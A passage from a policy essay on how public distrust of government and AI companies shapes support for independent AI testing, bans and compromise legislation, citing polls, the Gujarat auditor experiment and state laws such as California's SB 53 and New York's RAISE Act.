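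Vigers and Lall do not break these answers down by trust in companies or government, so we cannot tell what people who distrust both wanted. They do show that people who distrusted AI favoured caution. Among respondents who wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, 30% trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop it as quickly as possible. However, 80% of all respondents chose the rules, so many people who trust AI must want them too.

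Independent testing may be popular because it seems to avoid a choice between trusting the government and trusting the developers, when both are distrusted. But under the White House accord, the companies choose and pay the experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, so the result would still depend partly on both the developers and the government. Gallup did not define "independent" in its question, and some of the 72% might not accept an auditor whom OpenAI could replace.

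Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. In an experiment with the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, the state's environmental regulator instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other auditors repeat some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) found that these auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and that the factories then polluted less. The government still ran the scheme, but no official or factory could pick a friendly auditor. Congress could adopt a similar arrangement for AI without first winning more public trust.

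A ban might also appeal to people who distrust officials, because it leaves officials fewer decisions to make. Enforcing a ban mainly requires finding out whether anyone is breaking it, whereas an inspector who decides whether a model is safe enough needs good judgement and may be open to pressure. If people reasoned this way, trust in government should affect their support for a ban much less than it affects their support for slowing AI.

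Bullock and colleagues' results give little sign of that. After adjusting for perceived risk, trust in government had a slightly weaker relationship with support for bans than with support for slowing AI, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used the single question about trust. Average support was also nearly the same, at 4.7 out of 7 for bans and 4.8 for slowing AI. Two of the three bans were global, so people may have thought those bans would require even more trust in governments than a domestic rule.

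No one seems to have offered Americans all three choices in one question and compared the answers by respondents' level of trust. The safest conclusion for now is that people prefer independent testing to government testing, and that many would also accept a ban on the most advanced systems. A person can consistently support both, such as testing for today's models and a ban on superintelligence.

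### How distrust could still block a law

A distrustful public may want regulation and still make it harder to pass. Sponsors usually have to offer concessions to a bill's opponents, and in AI that often means giving developers something, such as lower penalties or preemption of state laws. Voters who distrust the companies may take such a concession as proof that the companies wrote the bill, even if more trusting voters would see it as an ordinary compromise. Legislators who expect that reaction may prefer not to make a deal at all.

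Developers can do little about this distrust. If a company supports a bill, critics can call it regulatory capture, as Sacks did with Anthropic. If it asks for changes first, they can say it has weakened the law. If it opposes the bill, politicians who dislike regulation can cite its objections. Each side can find a reason to suspect whatever the company does, so its support gives a legislator little political protection.

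The polls do not show that voters punish compromise in this way. Verasight found that 43% of Americans thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, but it did not ask whether people would oppose a good law for that reason. Someone can think that OpenAI supports audits for selfish reasons and still want the audits. A pollster could test this by describing the same bill to everyone and telling only half of them that the largest developers support it.

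The best academic evidence is indirect. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) used surveys of up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that people who trust strangers tend to hold more moderate views on government intervention and redistribution. It suggests that trusting societies may be better at carrying out controversial policies. In a distrustful society, more people would insist on either a very strict law or none. But the study measured trust in other people, not in companies or Congress, and it did not follow any bill through a legislature.

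It is hard to establish that distrust blocked a deal on preemption, though it appears to have. Unions and safety groups objected to losing state laws, and they would have had reason to object even if they had trusted every AI company. Distrust would be a better explanation if developers' support for a bill led these groups to reject it even though it gave them nearly everything they wanted.

State laws provide some evidence against the theory. California's legislature passed SB 53 after Anthropic endorsed it. New York cut the penalties in its RAISE Act by 90%, a concession that could easily have looked like capture, and the act still became law. But Democrats controlled both states and did not need Republican votes. In the US Senate, where sponsors will need votes from both parties, suspicion of a compromise could hurt a bill more.
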